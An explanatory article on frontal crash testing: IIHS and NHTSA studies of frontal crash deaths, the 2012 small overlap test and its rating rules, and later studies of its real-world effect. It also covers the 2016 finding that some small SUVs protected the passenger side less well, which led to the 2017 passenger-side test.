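| Small overlap | 24% | This type was the most common where intrusion contributed to injuries |
| Center impact with a tree, pole or post | 19% | All but two vehicles prevented substantial intrusion |
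| Underride, where the car goes beneath a taller vehicle | 12% (14 people) | Half of the cases were fatal |

These groups cover about 85 percent of the people. No crash test could have addressed some of the cases, such as a car that went off an open drawbridge.

The full-width result is very good news for NHTSA's program. Only about seven of the 116 people were in the kind of crash it tests, and none of them died. Zuby doubts this would have been true 20 or 30 years earlier. The moderate overlap result is also encouraging, because the cabins gave way only in crashes much faster than 40 mph.

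Small overlap crashes, which typically involved a fifth or less of the car's front, made up 24 percent of all the cases but 43 percent of those with a lot of intrusion. Even a well-rated cabin could collapse when the impact missed the frame rails.

### How NHTSA sorted 122 deaths

Bean, Kahane and colleagues (2009), in *Fatalities in Frontal Crashes Despite Seat Belts and Air Bags*, used the same database to find out why each person had died. They looked at every belted driver or front passenger in CDS who died in a frontal crash through 2007 in a vehicle of model year 2000 or later. They began with 139 cases and dropped 17, including an apparent suicide at 96 mph and several people who turned out not to have been wearing their belts.

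The six-person team included engineers, crash investigators and a statistician. One member wrote up each case using a standard template, and the whole group discussed it until they agreed. They listed every factor that made the death more likely and marked the most important as primary, roughly meaning that without it the person would probably have lived. Finally, they put each case into one of six bins. Twelve cases fit two bins, so the team chose the more important one.

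| Bin | Deaths | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exceedingly severe crash or freak event | 49 | A car going the wrong way on a highway hit a Ford Taurus with five stars and a good IIHS rating |
| Corner or oblique impact | 29 | The front corner of a Mitsubishi Lancer hit a Chevrolet Suburban nearly twice its weight |
| Underride of the rear or side of a heavy vehicle | 17 | A car slid under the back of a semitrailer |
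| Vulnerable occupant | 15 | An 80-year-old died from chest injuries although nothing had intruded into her space |
| Tall, narrow object, hit in the center | 4 | A car struck a tree between its frame rails |
| Other | 8 | A seat belt tore loose from its anchor |

The main finding was that very few of the crashes resembled the official tests. When a car hit something squarely enough for its frame rails, the strong part of the car, to absorb the impact, belted people died only if the crash was extremely severe or they were unusually vulnerable. In the other fatal crashes, the most common problem was that the rails went past the object, went under it or bent sideways.

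The bins depend on judgment, as the team acknowledges, because nobody can rerun a crash to check what would have changed the outcome. For example, a 75-year-old driver might die after hitting a tree because the airbag fired late. If this driver would have survived with a prompt airbag, and a 30-year-old would have survived with the late one, both the tree and the driver's age count as primary. In a corner collision between a Dodge Neon and a Ford Escort, the Neon's steering wheel moved 13 inches toward the driver, killing them. Both cars had done badly in the IIHS offset test, but the team didn't treat that as a primary factor because the newest designs showed the same damage in other corner crashes.

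The largest bin, the 49 crashes classed as exceedingly severe, deserves the most suspicion because the team set no speed threshold for it. Calling a crash unsurvivable excuses the car, so a generous team could hide design problems in this bin. The factor lists suggest that it didn't hide many corner crashes. Poor contact with the frame rails because of a narrow or off-center impact was a secondary factor in only three of the 49 cases, and an oblique angle was a factor in seven. Moving all of them would at most raise the corner and oblique count from 29 to 39 and cut the severe group to 39, and no more than three of the moved cases would be corner impacts.

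The sample also included some cars that had done badly in crash tests. A vehicle sold as a 2000 model could have a design from 1995 or earlier. Poor test performance contributed to 25 of the 122 deaths but was a primary factor in only two.

### Why the small overlap share depends on the definition

The 29 of 122 crashes come to 24 percent, which matches the small overlap share in the IIHS study only by coincidence. Thirteen of the 29 were oblique crashes that the team didn't classify as corner impacts. They were deadly because of the angle of the force, not because the other object missed the frame rails. Counting only corner impacts gives a smaller number, which still depends on the rule used to classify them.

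| Rule for counting | Deaths out of 122 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corner impact was the main bin | 16 | 13% |
| Measured damage was confined to the corner on the victim's side | 18 | 15% |
| Corner impact was either the main or the second bin | 19 | 16% |
| Corner or oblique impact was the main bin | 29 | 24% |

The measured rule avoids some of the team's judgment, but it needs a definition of overlap. A car can have shallow scrapes across half its front and deep crushing only at one edge, so the width of the damage isn't enough. Bean and colleagues took six measurements of crush depth across the front, squared them, and divided the average square by the largest. Squaring makes sense because the energy a car absorbs is roughly proportional to the square of the crush depth. If the depths are 60, 30, 10, 0, 0 and 0 centimeters, the average square is 767 and the largest is 3,600, so the effective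 overlap is 21 percent. The team used the smaller of this figure and the share of the front with direct damage, and counted anything below 25 percent as a corner crash. It also counted cases investigators had already coded as corner damage.

Those codes miss many small overlap crashes. They record how much of the outer sheet metal the impact damaged, with one code for damage 16 inches wide or less at a corner, but not whether the frame rails absorbed any energy. NHTSA (2011) estimated where the rails would be in 11 sizes of vehicle, then used crush measurements to find crashes where the impact missed them. In CDS data from 2005 to 2008, the damage codes identified 87 fatal cases. The crush measurements added 38, and oblique hits to the front fender added 6, so the codes alone missed about a third of the total.

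The IIHS sample also differs from NHTSA's in ways unrelated to overlap. It includes people who survived with serious injuries, and it leaves out vehicles without a good rating. The IIHS researchers sorted crashes by damage, whereas NHTSA's team first set aside those it considered too severe to survive. Chance also affects the results, because with only 116 people, a share of 24 percent has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, even if the cases were a simple random sample.

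Other published figures vary even more. *Development of a Frontal Small Overlap Crashworthiness Evaluation Test* (2013), the article on how IIHS designed its new test, defines a small overlap crash as one that loads the car mainly outside its frame rails. It cites a 2004 Swedish study in which 34 percent of fatal frontal crashes were of this kind. Bean and colleagues also give 34 percent, but NHTSA gives 48 percent for Swedish research by the same lead author in the same year. Small overlap crashes were a substantial part of the problem in all these sources. But the difference between 13 percent in one study and 24 percent in another doesn't show that the problem was growing, because the studies defined these crashes differently.

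### What a large share doesn't show

It is tempting to look at these results and conclude that the testers had been working on the wrong crashes. By 2009 Americans had been crashing cars into full-width barriers for 30 years, and only 6 percent of the serious cases in good cars were full-width crashes. Yet a successful test would produce exactly this pattern. Suppose a program tests one type of crash, and cars become much safer in it while nothing else changes:

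| Deaths per billion miles | Before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| Tested type of crash | 8 | 2 |
| Untested type of crash | 2 | 2 |
| Untested share of all deaths | 20% | 50% |

The share of deaths from crash types the test doesn't cover has more than doubled, but nobody is worse off, and there are six fewer deaths per billion miles. If the test had achieved nothing, the share would have stayed at 20 percent, which would look reassuring. A test that prevented every death in the crashes it covers would raise the share to 100 percent.

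Real death rates show the same problem with shares. The table below covers drivers and right-front passengers of cars and light trucks. The frontal figures are from Bean and colleagues, and the rate for other crashes is calculated from their totals.

| | 1979 | 2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal share of deaths | 51.4% | 45.4% | 6 points lower |
| Frontal deaths per billion miles | 11.09 | 4.23 | 62% lower |
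| Other deaths per billion miles | 10.50 | 5.08 | 52% lower |

The death rate in frontal crashes fell by more than half in 28 years. Their share of all crash deaths hardly changed because other crashes became less deadly too, helped by side airbags and wider use of seat belts, so the share alone understates the improvement. The lower death rate doesn't prove that crash tests were responsible, though. Rates dropped sharply during two recessions and didn't rise again afterward, and drunk driving declined before the mid-1990s.

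To find out whether effort had gone to the wrong place, researchers would need at least three rates, including deaths in small overlap crashes per billion miles for older and newer designs. If that rate fell along with deaths in the tested crashes, the improvements also helped in corner crashes. If it stayed flat, they helped only in the tested crashes, and if it rose, some change made for the test may have made corner crashes worse. Researchers can't calculate this rate from samples that include only people who died or were seriously injured, because those samples leave out the miles driven.

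A second measure is the chance of dying in a small overlap crash compared with a moderate overlap crash at the same speed. This would show where a car protects people least, regardless of how often each crash happens. Calculating it requires data on survivors as well as deaths, and a reliable estimate of speed. According to research that Bean and colleagues cite, NHTSA's standard software underestimated the change in speed by 29 percent when less than half of the front was involved. A corner crash with a true change of 35 mph would appear in the data as about 25 mph, which makes corner crashes look deadlier at a given speed than they are.

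Some indirect evidence on this second rate comes from airbags, which reduced the risk of death for belted drivers by an estimated 25 percent when the main damage was at the center or across the front, but by only 13 percent when it was toward one side. Protection seems to have been weaker away from the center, but the side category also includes ordinary offset crashes in which a frame rail worked as intended, so the figures can't isolate small overlaps.

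The third rate is the number of deaths per billion miles that a different test could have prevented when the program chose its first one, and it is the rate that could justify calling the effort misdirected. If redesigning the corners in 1979 would have saved two lives per billion miles and redesigning for full-width crashes saved six, NHTSA chose correctly, no matter how large a share of deaths corner crashes later caused. Nobody can observe what the other choice would have done, but researchers could at least estimate how many deaths each type of crash was causing at the time.

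Neither IIHS nor NHTSA needed to show a past mistake to justify new work. From the weighted data, Bean and colleagues estimated that corner, oblique and narrow-object crashes that weren't exceedingly severe killed about 1,100 belted people in 2007. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), virtually all vehicles were earning good ratings in the moderate overlap test by the time IIHS added another test, so the old one gave manufacturers little further reason to improve. Extending the structure outward was also an obvious remedy for small overlaps.

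How common a type of crash is can't settle whether to add a test for it. Center impacts made up 19 percent of the IIHS cases, compared with 24 percent for small overlaps, but the cabins nearly always held. Almost half of those vehicles had hit something else before they ran off the road and struck the pole, which could have thrown people out of position. IIHS had also crashed some good-rated vehicles into a 10-inch pole, and the injury risks recorded by the dummies didn't match the chest and abdominal injuries of real people. Zuby concluded that the dummies and the chest limits might need revision. A pole test with the existing dummy would have given manufacturers a new score to improve, with little assurance that improving it would save anyone.

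## Adding the small overlap test in 2012

Small overlap crashes were easier to turn into a test than center pole crashes, because the cabin often collapsed in them, and testers can measure a collapse without a better dummy. IIHS reproduced these crashes in its laboratory and published its first ratings in August 2012. According to Automotive Fleet, the only others running such a test in the United States or Europe at the time were some manufacturers, on their own proving grounds.

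### The barrier and the car

In IIHS's *Small Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Crash Test Protocol (Version I)* (2012), the car hits a barrier at 40 mph with 25 percent of its width on the driver's side. The tolerances are the same as in the moderate overlap test, 0.6 mph for speed and one percentage point for overlap. On a car 185 centimeters wide, the barrier covers about 46 centimeters, and one percentage point is less than 2 centimeters.

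The barrier is a vertical steel plate 38 millimeters thick and 5 feet tall, higher than the hood of an ordinary sedan. The edge nearest the middle of the car curves away, and the side of the barrier sits further back so that a car sliding past doesn't hit it a second time. The barrier in the older moderate overlap test has a honeycomb face that crushes and absorbs some of the energy, much as the front of another car would. The steel plate is rigid and absorbs almost none, so the car's own structure must absorb nearly all the energy the car loses in the crash.

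The driver is the same belted dummy as in the moderate overlap test. Before the crash, technicians paint the left front tire white and mark 18 points on the driver's side of the car. They measure the positions of these points before and after the crash. Six of the points are on the hinge pillar, the post that carries the front door's hinges. The others include the footrest, the pedals, the dashboard, the steering wheel and the rocker panel, the beam under the door.

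For each model, IIHS tests the most popular body type, judged mainly by the number of insurance policies, with typical equipment. For a midsize luxury sedan in 2012, that meant two-wheel drive, a six-cylinder engine, a sunroof and leather seats. For pickups it meant the crew cab, which helps explain why IIHS didn't at first test the weaker SuperCab version of the F-150. Under the protocol, a rating applies only to the body type tested, although sedans and hatchbacks usually share a rating.

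### From the corner of the car to the driver's head

The main crush-zone structures are in the middle half of the car's front, so the barrier crumples the weak bumper, headlight and fender and passes beside the frame rail without loading it much. The car still has most of its speed when it enters the next stage of the crash.

The barrier then hits the front wheel and pushes it and the suspension backward, toward the hinge pillar and the footwell. If the hinge pillar bends, the door opening changes shape and the hinges can tear off. If the footwell gives way, the floor and pedals move toward the driver's feet. Because the frame rail doesn't slow the car first, the cabin has to resist the force almost by itself. IIHS said manufacturers could deal with this by making the cabin stronger or by extending the crush structure outward so that the barrier hits it.

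Top Gear Philippines' *US auto insurance group introduces new front crash test* describes how the cabin of the Lexus IS failed, with up to 10 times as much intrusion as in the Volvo S60. The wheel moved back into the footwell, which collapsed, and the A-pillar, the post beside the windshield, bent. The collapsing structure trapped the dummy's left foot, and its right foot was wedged under the brake pedal.

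A driver can also be hurt when the cabin keeps its shape. The barrier pushes the front of the car sideways as well as back, while the driver keeps moving in the original direction. Relative to the car, the driver moves forward and to the left, toward the A-pillar. The deforming structure may also push the steering wheel and its airbag to the right. The driver's head, which would hit the middle of the airbag in a full-width crash, then hits near its left edge and can slide off.

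A side curtain, an airbag that drops from the roof along the side windows, could catch the head, but manufacturers designed them mainly for crashes in which another car hits the door. In Automotive Fleet's *At a Glance* (2013), IIHS president Adrian Lund described a "gray zone" between the front and side airbags. Some curtains inflated too late or didn't extend far enough forward to cover that zone, and some didn't inflate at all.

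The dummies moved quite differently in the first cars tested. IIHS's *Small Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Rating Protocol* (2024) uses several of these cars as examples. In the Acura TL and the Infiniti G, the head stayed on the front airbag until it bounced back. In the Volvo S60, which had a narrow airbag, the head pressed into it briefly and then slid into the gap beside the curtain. The head barely touched the airbag in the Volkswagen CC and missed it completely in the Lincoln MKZ. In the Lexus IS, no side airbag protected the head, and most of it went out past the plane of the window. Mays (2012), in *Mercedes, Lexus and Audi Fail Latest IIHS Crash Tests*, reported that the side curtains deployed in only six of the 11 cars, and that four of those didn't reach far enough forward.

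### Grading what the dummy's sensors miss

A dummy that slides past an airbag may record low forces by luck, so in the small overlap test IIHS gave more weight to how the dummy moves. A poor grade for restraints and dummy movement adds 10 demerits, compared with 4 in the moderate overlap test. A poor grade for structure also adds 10, and 20 demerits make a car poor overall. A car with both poor grades is therefore rated poor even if every sensor reading is good. In the moderate overlap test, the same two grades would add up to 14 demerits, a marginal rating.

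The restraints grade has its own demerits. A head that slides partly off the airbag adds 1 demerit, and a head that misses it adds 2. A side curtain that doesn't reach far enough forward adds 1, and one that doesn't deploy adds 2. A steering wheel whose center moves more than 10 centimeters sideways adds 1, and one that moves more than 15 centimeters adds 2. A car with 0 or 1 demerits gets a good grade, 2 or 3 acceptable, 4 or 5 marginal, and 6 or more poor. If the head misses the airbag, the curtain doesn't deploy and the steering wheel moves 12 centimeters sideways, the car has 5 demerits and a marginal grade for restraints. If the wheel moves 16 centimeters instead, the car has 6 demerits and a poor grade.

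For structure, IIHS grades the lower and upper parts of the cabin separately and uses the worse grade, so an intact dashboard can't make up for a collapsed footwell. This matters in this crash because the wheel hits the lower part first.

### The first 11 cars

IIHS began with 2012 midsize luxury and near-luxury sedans because expensive cars usually get new safety features first. The ratings below are from Insurance Journal, and the last column adds some of the damage described in the other accounts.

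| Rating | Cars | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Acura TL, Volvo S60 | The S60 was the only car with a good grade for structure |
| Acceptable | Infiniti G | The dummy's head stayed on the airbag |
| Marginal | Acura TSX, BMW 3 Series, Lincoln MKZ, Volkswagen CC | The CC's door came off, which IIHS had never seen before |
| Poor | Mercedes-Benz C-Class, Lexus IS, Audi A4, Lexus ES 350 | All four had poor structure, and the A4's door opened |

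A car could lose its door and still do better than four others. Under the current rules, an open door means an automatic poor grade for restraints, which adds 10 demerits. That is enough for a marginal rating overall, but a poor rating requires another 10 from elsewhere.

By 2012 virtually every new car earned a good rating in the moderate overlap test, so a buyer could have learned almost nothing from those ratings about how these 11 would do in the small overlap test. Lund said that most manufacturers designed their cars to do very well in the moderate overlap test and NHTSA's full-width test, while nobody had dealt with small overlaps. The results support him, and the S60 is the best evidence against the other possible explanation, that the new crash was too severe for cars of the time. Its cabin moved only a few inches and looked much the same as it had after a moderate overlap test,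 so a car already on sale in the same class could pass.

Chance could partly explain the one-grade difference between the TSX, rated marginal, and the Infiniti G, rated acceptable, but it is a much weaker explanation for the tenfold difference in intrusion between the Lexus IS and the S60.

### Why the Volvo held up

Volvo had reinforced the S60's upper rails, which run along the tops of the fenders, above and outside the main frame rails. It had also put a steel cross member under the instrument panel to brace the cabin from side to side. These parts reflected Volvo's long practice, dating from the late 1980s, of running similar small overlap crashes and using the results to design new models. For more than 20 years, it paid for this work without getting credit for it in any public rating.

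IIHS said that some other manufacturers also had their own small overlap tests, but only Volvo got a good grade for structure in the first group. Running the crash probably matters less than changing the design in response to the result. Volvo's own work was uneven, since the S60's cabin held but its narrow airbag let the head slide off. The car still rated good overall because a head that slides partly off adds one demerit, which isn't enough on its own to lower the restraints grade.

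The Acura TL also earned a good overall rating, even though its structure wasn't good, because its airbag kept hold of the dummy's head. A buyer who looked only at the overall rating wouldn't have known that the S60 would probably have better protected a taller driver, or one sitting closer to the wheel, from a collapsing cabin.

### The next groups

IIHS tested midsize family sedans next and published the results in December 2012. *Honda Shines, Toyota Falls in Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2012) describes the results as a major improvement on the first group's. Some manufacturers had used the time between the two rounds to change their cars. The Ford Fusion's rating, for instance, applied only to cars built from January 2013, and the Nissan Altima's only to cars built after November 2012. Russ Rader, an IIHS spokesman, said that IIHS had told manufacturers the test conditions, and that some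 of those able to make changes chose to.

The family sedans' better results therefore don't mean that they had been safer than luxury cars all along. A Fusion built in early December and one built in January could look identical, but only the later one had the rating. Used-car buyers would need to check the date of manufacture.

Most new cars already qualified for IIHS's Top Safety Pick award, so IIHS added a higher one, Top Safety Pick+, to give manufacturers a new goal. To earn it, a car needed a good or acceptable small overlap rating and good ratings in the front, side, rear and roof-strength tests. Allowing an acceptable rating was sensible for a new test because manufacturers could earn one without waiting for the next redesign.

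Some manufacturers objected, worried that designing for the test could affect how their cars handled. Toyota, which had more Top Safety Picks than any other company that year, said that it would respond to the challenge but that no single solution would work for every car. Its caution was reasonable, because a manufacturer could strengthen the cabin, widen the front structure or change the airbags, and the S60 and the TL had earned the same rating with different strengths.

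Progress was slower among small cars. By 2014 IIHS had tested 32 of them and rated 19 (59 percent) good or acceptable and 13 marginal or poor. Of the first 11 luxury cars, 27 percent were rated good or acceptable, but those were tested two years earlier.

### What manufacturers changed

By June 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, according to Automotive Fleet's *IIHS Considers Passenger Side Crash Testing*. Nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating, but about 25 did not.

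The most common change was to strengthen the occupant compartment. Manufacturers used a different material or added a few millimeters of thickness (IIHS, 2016). Many of the changes came in the middle of a model's life. *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection* lists the Buick Encore, Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5, Toyota Camry and Toyota RAV4 as cars that improved their scores without a full redesign. According to the same article, IIHS tested the Chevrolet Equinox and GMC Terrain only after General Motors had updated their structure. Because untested weak designs don't count as poor, omissions like these make the early results look slightly better than the cars on sale were.

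Manufacturers also reinforced footwells, adjusted seat belts and airbags, and programmed side curtains to deploy in this kind of crash. Porsche engineers told Jalopnik for *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher* that meeting the test's requirements had added 110 pounds to the Cayenne, a midsize SUV. That is over 2 percent of the weight of a 4,500-pound vehicle, and the extra weight raises owners' fuel costs.

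When the program began, about 10 percent of the vehicles IIHS tested rated good and 40 percent rated poor. IIHS reported that by March 2023, virtually every vehicle it tested rated good. By then it had also added a passenger-side test, after finding that improvements on the driver's side didn't always carry over to the passenger side. The ratings show that manufacturers learned to protect a dummy in this particular crash, but they don't measure how many drivers' lives this saved.

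### Whether drivers of good-rated cars die less often

Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, compared the ratings with driver death rates in real crashes from 2012 to 2020. Both work for IIHS, which paid for the study. For each rating, they divided the number of drivers who died in frontal crashes by the number involved in police-reported frontal crashes.

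This approach differs from Kahane's, which compared two drivers in the same collision. Teoh and Monfort could include cars that hit trees and poles, but the drivers and cars they compared were not in the same crash. They therefore used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the chance of an outcome such as death. They adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the type and weight of the vehicle, and the number of vehicles in the crash.

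| Small overlap rating | Driver's risk of death in a frontal crash, compared with a poor-rated car |
|---|---|
| Good | 12% lower |
| Acceptable | 11% lower |
| Marginal | 5% lower (not statistically significant) |

The ratings are in the expected order, which is some evidence that they measure something real. But the gap between good and acceptable is only one percentage point, so the study gives buyers little reason to prefer one to the other. Kahane had found much the same with NHTSA's early scores.

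Other factors could explain the 12 percent difference. The abstract lists no adjustment for seat belt use or car age. Good ratings became common over these years, so good-rated cars were probably newer on average and may have had other improvements, such as automatic brakes that reduced the speed of impact. If drivers of good-rated cars wore their seat belts more often, some of the difference would come from that.

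*Small Overlap, Big Difference*, from Collision Repair, reports that the study found a 6 percent benefit for good-rated cars across all crashes, not just frontal ones. This fits the idea that the benefit came from better frontal protection. Frontal crashes caused about 45 percent of deaths in cars and light trucks in 2007, according to Bean and colleagues. If good-rated cars were 12 percent safer in frontal crashes and no safer in any others, the overall difference would therefore be about 5 percent. If good-rated cars had simply attracted more careful drivers, who had milder crashes of every kind, the overall difference should have been nearer to 12 percent.

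### A larger estimate from 2026

IIHS has since published a higher figure. In a preprint, *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026) compared good-rated vehicles with all lower-rated ones. The death rate of front-seat occupants in frontal crashes was lower in good-rated vehicles, by 20 percent for belted occupants and 25 percent for unbelted ones. They estimated that the driver-side small overlap test had saved 3,592 lives by 2024.

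They calculated this from the number of deaths that would have happened if the share of good-rated vehicles had stayed where it was in the test's first year:

lives saved = deaths × E × (share good now − share good at the start) ÷ (1 − E × share good now)

E is the effectiveness. Suppose E is 0.20 and 1,000 belted people die in a year when 60 percent of vehicles are rated good, up from 10 percent at the start. The formula gives 1,000 × 0.20 × 0.50 ÷ 0.88, or about 114 lives saved.

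The result depends heavily on E, and the 20 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the 2023 study. Schumacher and colleagues call their figure slightly higher than the earlier ones, but they compared good vehicles with a mixture of acceptable, marginal and poor ones, which should give a smaller difference than a comparison with poor vehicles alone. If the mixture were equal parts of each, Teoh and Monfort's figures would imply that good vehicles were only about 7 percent safer than the rest. With E at 0.07, the example above gives about 37 lives instead of 114.

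The preprint's figure is probably larger because it counts deaths per registered vehicle without adjusting for the driver's age or sex or the vehicle's weight, the same problem Kahane found in the Volvo and Corvette death rates. The preprint separates belted from unbelted people, which removes one source of error, and includes only vehicles with certain safety equipment, but many other differences remain. The 2023 study is the better guide to what the rating means for a driver who has already crashed.

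### What 12 percent implies for small overlap crashes

The 12 percent reduction covers all frontal crashes, because federal databases don't have enough detail to pick out small overlaps. The test made manufacturers change many cars, and if those changes helped only in small overlap crashes, the reduction there must have been much larger.

Suppose small overlap crashes cause a share s of driver deaths in frontal crashes among poor-rated cars, and a good rating reduces the risk of death in those crashes by a fraction r. If the risk in other frontal crashes stays the same, the overall reduction is s × r. The share was 24 percent in the 2009 IIHS study, so for an overall reduction of 12 percent, 0.24 × r = 0.12, and r is 0.5. On these assumptions, a good rating halves a driver's risk of dying in a small overlap crash.

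Suppose 100 drivers die in frontal crashes in poor-rated cars, 24 of them in small overlap crashes. Had they been in good-rated cars in the same crashes, 12 of those 24 would have survived. The other 76 drivers would still have died, for a total of 88 deaths.

The 24 percent figure is a weak point because it includes people who survived with serious injuries. Using the other published shares gives very different results.

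| Share of frontal deaths in small overlaps | Where the share comes from | Implied reduction in small overlap risk |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | Bean and colleagues, corner impact as the main bin | 92% |
| 16% | Bean and colleagues, corner impact as the main or second bin | 75% |
| 24% | IIHS, deaths and serious injuries | 50% |
| 34% | Swedish study of fatal frontal crashes | 35% |

A reduction of 92 percent isn't believable, since many of these crashes are far more severe than the test. Either small overlap crashes accounted for more than 13 percent of deaths in poor-rated cars, or some of the 12 percent came from something other than small overlap protection. A higher share is plausible, because cars that protect people badly in small overlap crashes should have more of their deaths in those crashes.

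The calculation also assumes that the 12 percent difference is exact and that the rating caused all of it. If belts, newer technology or chance account for half of the difference, then with the 24 percent share the estimated reduction in small overlap risk falls from 50 to 25 percent.

Finally, the repairs may have helped in other frontal crashes. A stronger cabin should hold up better in a fast moderate overlap crash, the kind in which cabins gave way in the 2009 study. If good-rated cars were 5 percent safer in the other 76 percent of frontal deaths, that would account for 3.8 of the 12 points. The remaining 8.2 points would mean a 34 percent reduction in small overlap deaths. The total benefit to drivers would be the same, but less of it would come from the crash IIHS chose to test.

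## Checking whether improvements reach beyond the tested crash

To check whether a repair helps outside the tested crash, a tester can run the crash again with only one feature changed and see whether the score holds. If a car that rates good when its left corner hits the barrier does about as well on its right corner, the manufacturer has probably made front corners safer in general. If it does much worse, the manufacturer may have strengthened only the corner that IIHS tested.

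### Changing one feature of the test

A follow-up test should change only one feature of the official crash, such as the side of the car, the body style, the speed, the angle or the dummy. If several change at once, nobody can tell which one caused a worse result. The test should also be a crash that buyers would expect a good score to cover. A failure at 100 mph would not show whether a carmaker had designed the car to the test, since no ordinary car would pass. A mirror image of the official crash is about as fair a variation as possible, because it keeps the same speed, barrier and overlap, and cars hit trees with their right corners too.

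A drop in the score can also come from chance. In the two small overlap tests of the Dodge Dart, the lower hinge pillar moved 14 centimeters (5.5 inches) further in one crash than in the other, so a gap of 2 or 3 inches between the left and right sides of a car is weak evidence of a real difference. Cars chosen because they scored well also tend to do slightly worse on a retest, because chance improved some of their first scores.

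To measure how much of an improvement carries over, testers need results from both before and after the repair. Suppose a pillar moved 15 inches on both sides of an old design, and the manufacturer's changes cut this to 5 inches on the left. If the right side still moves 15 inches, none of the improvement carried over. If it moves 10 inches, half of it did. Testers rarely have all four measurements, because nobody crashed the old design on the untested side.

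Luu points out that most people can rerun a computer chip benchmark under slightly different conditions, and that a dramatic change in the result suggests the vendor tuned the chip for the benchmark. But each crash test destroys a car, so outsiders mostly have to wait for the testers to try different conditions.

### Seven small SUVs hit on the other side

*Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection* reported in 2015 that IIHS had seen cars with reinforcements on the driver's side but not the passenger's side. Because of this, IIHS engineer Becky Mueller led a study of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Her team crashed the passenger's corner of each model into the same barrier at 40 mph.

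IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) lists the results. The ratings were provisional, because IIHS had no official passenger-side test yet.

| SUV (all rated good on the driver's side) | Passenger side | Front structure looked symmetrical | What happened in the passenger-side crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Yes | Slightly more intrusion than on the driver's side |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Yes | Almost identical structure, but a dummy's head slid between the airbags |
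| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Yes | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Yes | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | No | 10 inches more intrusion, and the door's hinge pillar tore off |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Yes | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | No | 13 inches more intrusion, and the door opened |

A buyer comparing these SUVs in 2015 would have seen seven identical ratings, but the passenger-side results covered the whole scale. Chance might explain the Tucson and the CR-V, as IIHS says, but it is a poor explanation for the RAV4, where the gap between the two sides was more than twice the gap between the two Darts.

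Before the crashes, engineers took off the bumper covers and compared the left and right sides. Only the RAV4 and the Rogue looked asymmetrical, and they had the most passenger-side intrusion. But two of the five that looked symmetrical, the Forester and the CX-5, also held up much worse on the right. IIHS thinks their manufacturers probably used a stronger or slightly thicker material on the driver's side alone, which nobody could see from outside. Visible differences were therefore a good warning sign, but a car that looked symmetrical still had to be crashed to find out whether it protected the passenger as well as the driver.

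In *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, the technical paper on the same crashes, Mueller and Nolan (2016) attribute the lower ratings mainly to intrusion. Some passenger dummies also recorded higher forces on the leg nearest the door than driver dummies did in the driver-side crashes.

The Encore's problem involved the driver and had nothing to do with intrusion. In a right-corner crash, the driver is on the far side from the impact and moves toward the middle of the car. The driver dummy's head went between the two front airbags, where it could have hit the dashboard. Mueller and Nolan found that far-side drivers generally had a lower risk of injury than the person nearest the impact, but the belts and airbags restrained some of them badly. They suggested that a passenger-side rating might need a driver dummy too. The driver-side test would not have shown this problem,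 although it was designed to protect drivers.

Seven SUVs are too few to estimate how many cars on the road had a weak right side, and IIHS had no passenger-side results from before the repairs. The study does show that a good rating on one corner did not guarantee a good rating on the other, even when the two looked alike.

### Reasons to fix the driver's side first

Manufacturers had a reasonable defense for improving the driver's side first. A car on the road always has a driver but often has no front passenger. David Zuby, the chief research officer of IIHS, also said the institute had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side in the short term if that let them improve more vehicles quickly.

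Strengthening only the driver's side at first can save more lives. Suppose that left-corner crashes kill 10 drivers a year in each of two models, right-corner crashes kill 3 front passengers in each, and a repair halves the deaths on the side it covers. Strengthening both sides of one model saves 6.5 lives a year. If strengthening the driver's side of both models takes the same amount of work, it saves 10. This is only good as a first step, though, because passenger deaths won't fall until manufacturers strengthen the other side too. According to IIHS, more than 1,600 right-front passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014, although only some of those were small overlap crashes on the right.

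Toyota's account matches Zuby's. In Meier (2016), *IIHS Finds Front Passenger Gets Less Crash Protection, May Add New Test*, the company said it had acted on the driver's side immediately instead of waiting to re-engineer both sides. It was strengthening both on its new platforms, beginning with the 2016 Prius. The Tucson supports the idea that a redesign fixes problems that a quick repair doesn't, because it was the newest design in the study and the previous Tucson had earned a poor rating on the driver's side.

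Cars are also not quite symmetrical. The parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals brace the driver's footwell, but the passenger's footwell lacks them. In the CR-V and the Tucson, the highest passenger-side intrusion was in the footwell. A small gap between the sides therefore doesn't mean that a manufacturer neglected passengers.

IIHS also repeated the moderate overlap test on the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4. The results differed little from those on the driver's side, and both vehicles would have earned good ratings. The RAV4, the worst performer in the small overlap study, evidently could protect passengers in a wider impact, so Toyota had not ignored them altogether.

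But Mueller herself gave another explanation for this result. Manufacturers sell many of these models around the world, and countries that drive on the left run the moderate overlap test on the right side of the car, where the driver sits. Only IIHS ran a small overlap test, and only on the left. So the two sides performed alike in the moderate overlap test, which had been run on each side somewhere, but not in the small overlap test. Meier suggests that the good result may itself be an example of manufacturers designing for the tests. Two vehicles can't settle the matter, but this explanation fits the pattern better than the idea that moderate overlap protection carries over by itself.

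IIHS shares some responsibility for the gap, because it published one word for a whole model when it had hit only one corner.

### What happened when the passenger's side counted

In 2017 IIHS made the passenger-side crash an official test. Its *Small Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Crash Test Protocol* (2017) covers both sides, with the passenger-side details in an appendix. The main differences are the side of the car that hits the barrier and a second dummy in the front passenger seat. For the 2018 model year, a car needed a good or acceptable passenger-side rating to earn the top award, Top Safety Pick+.

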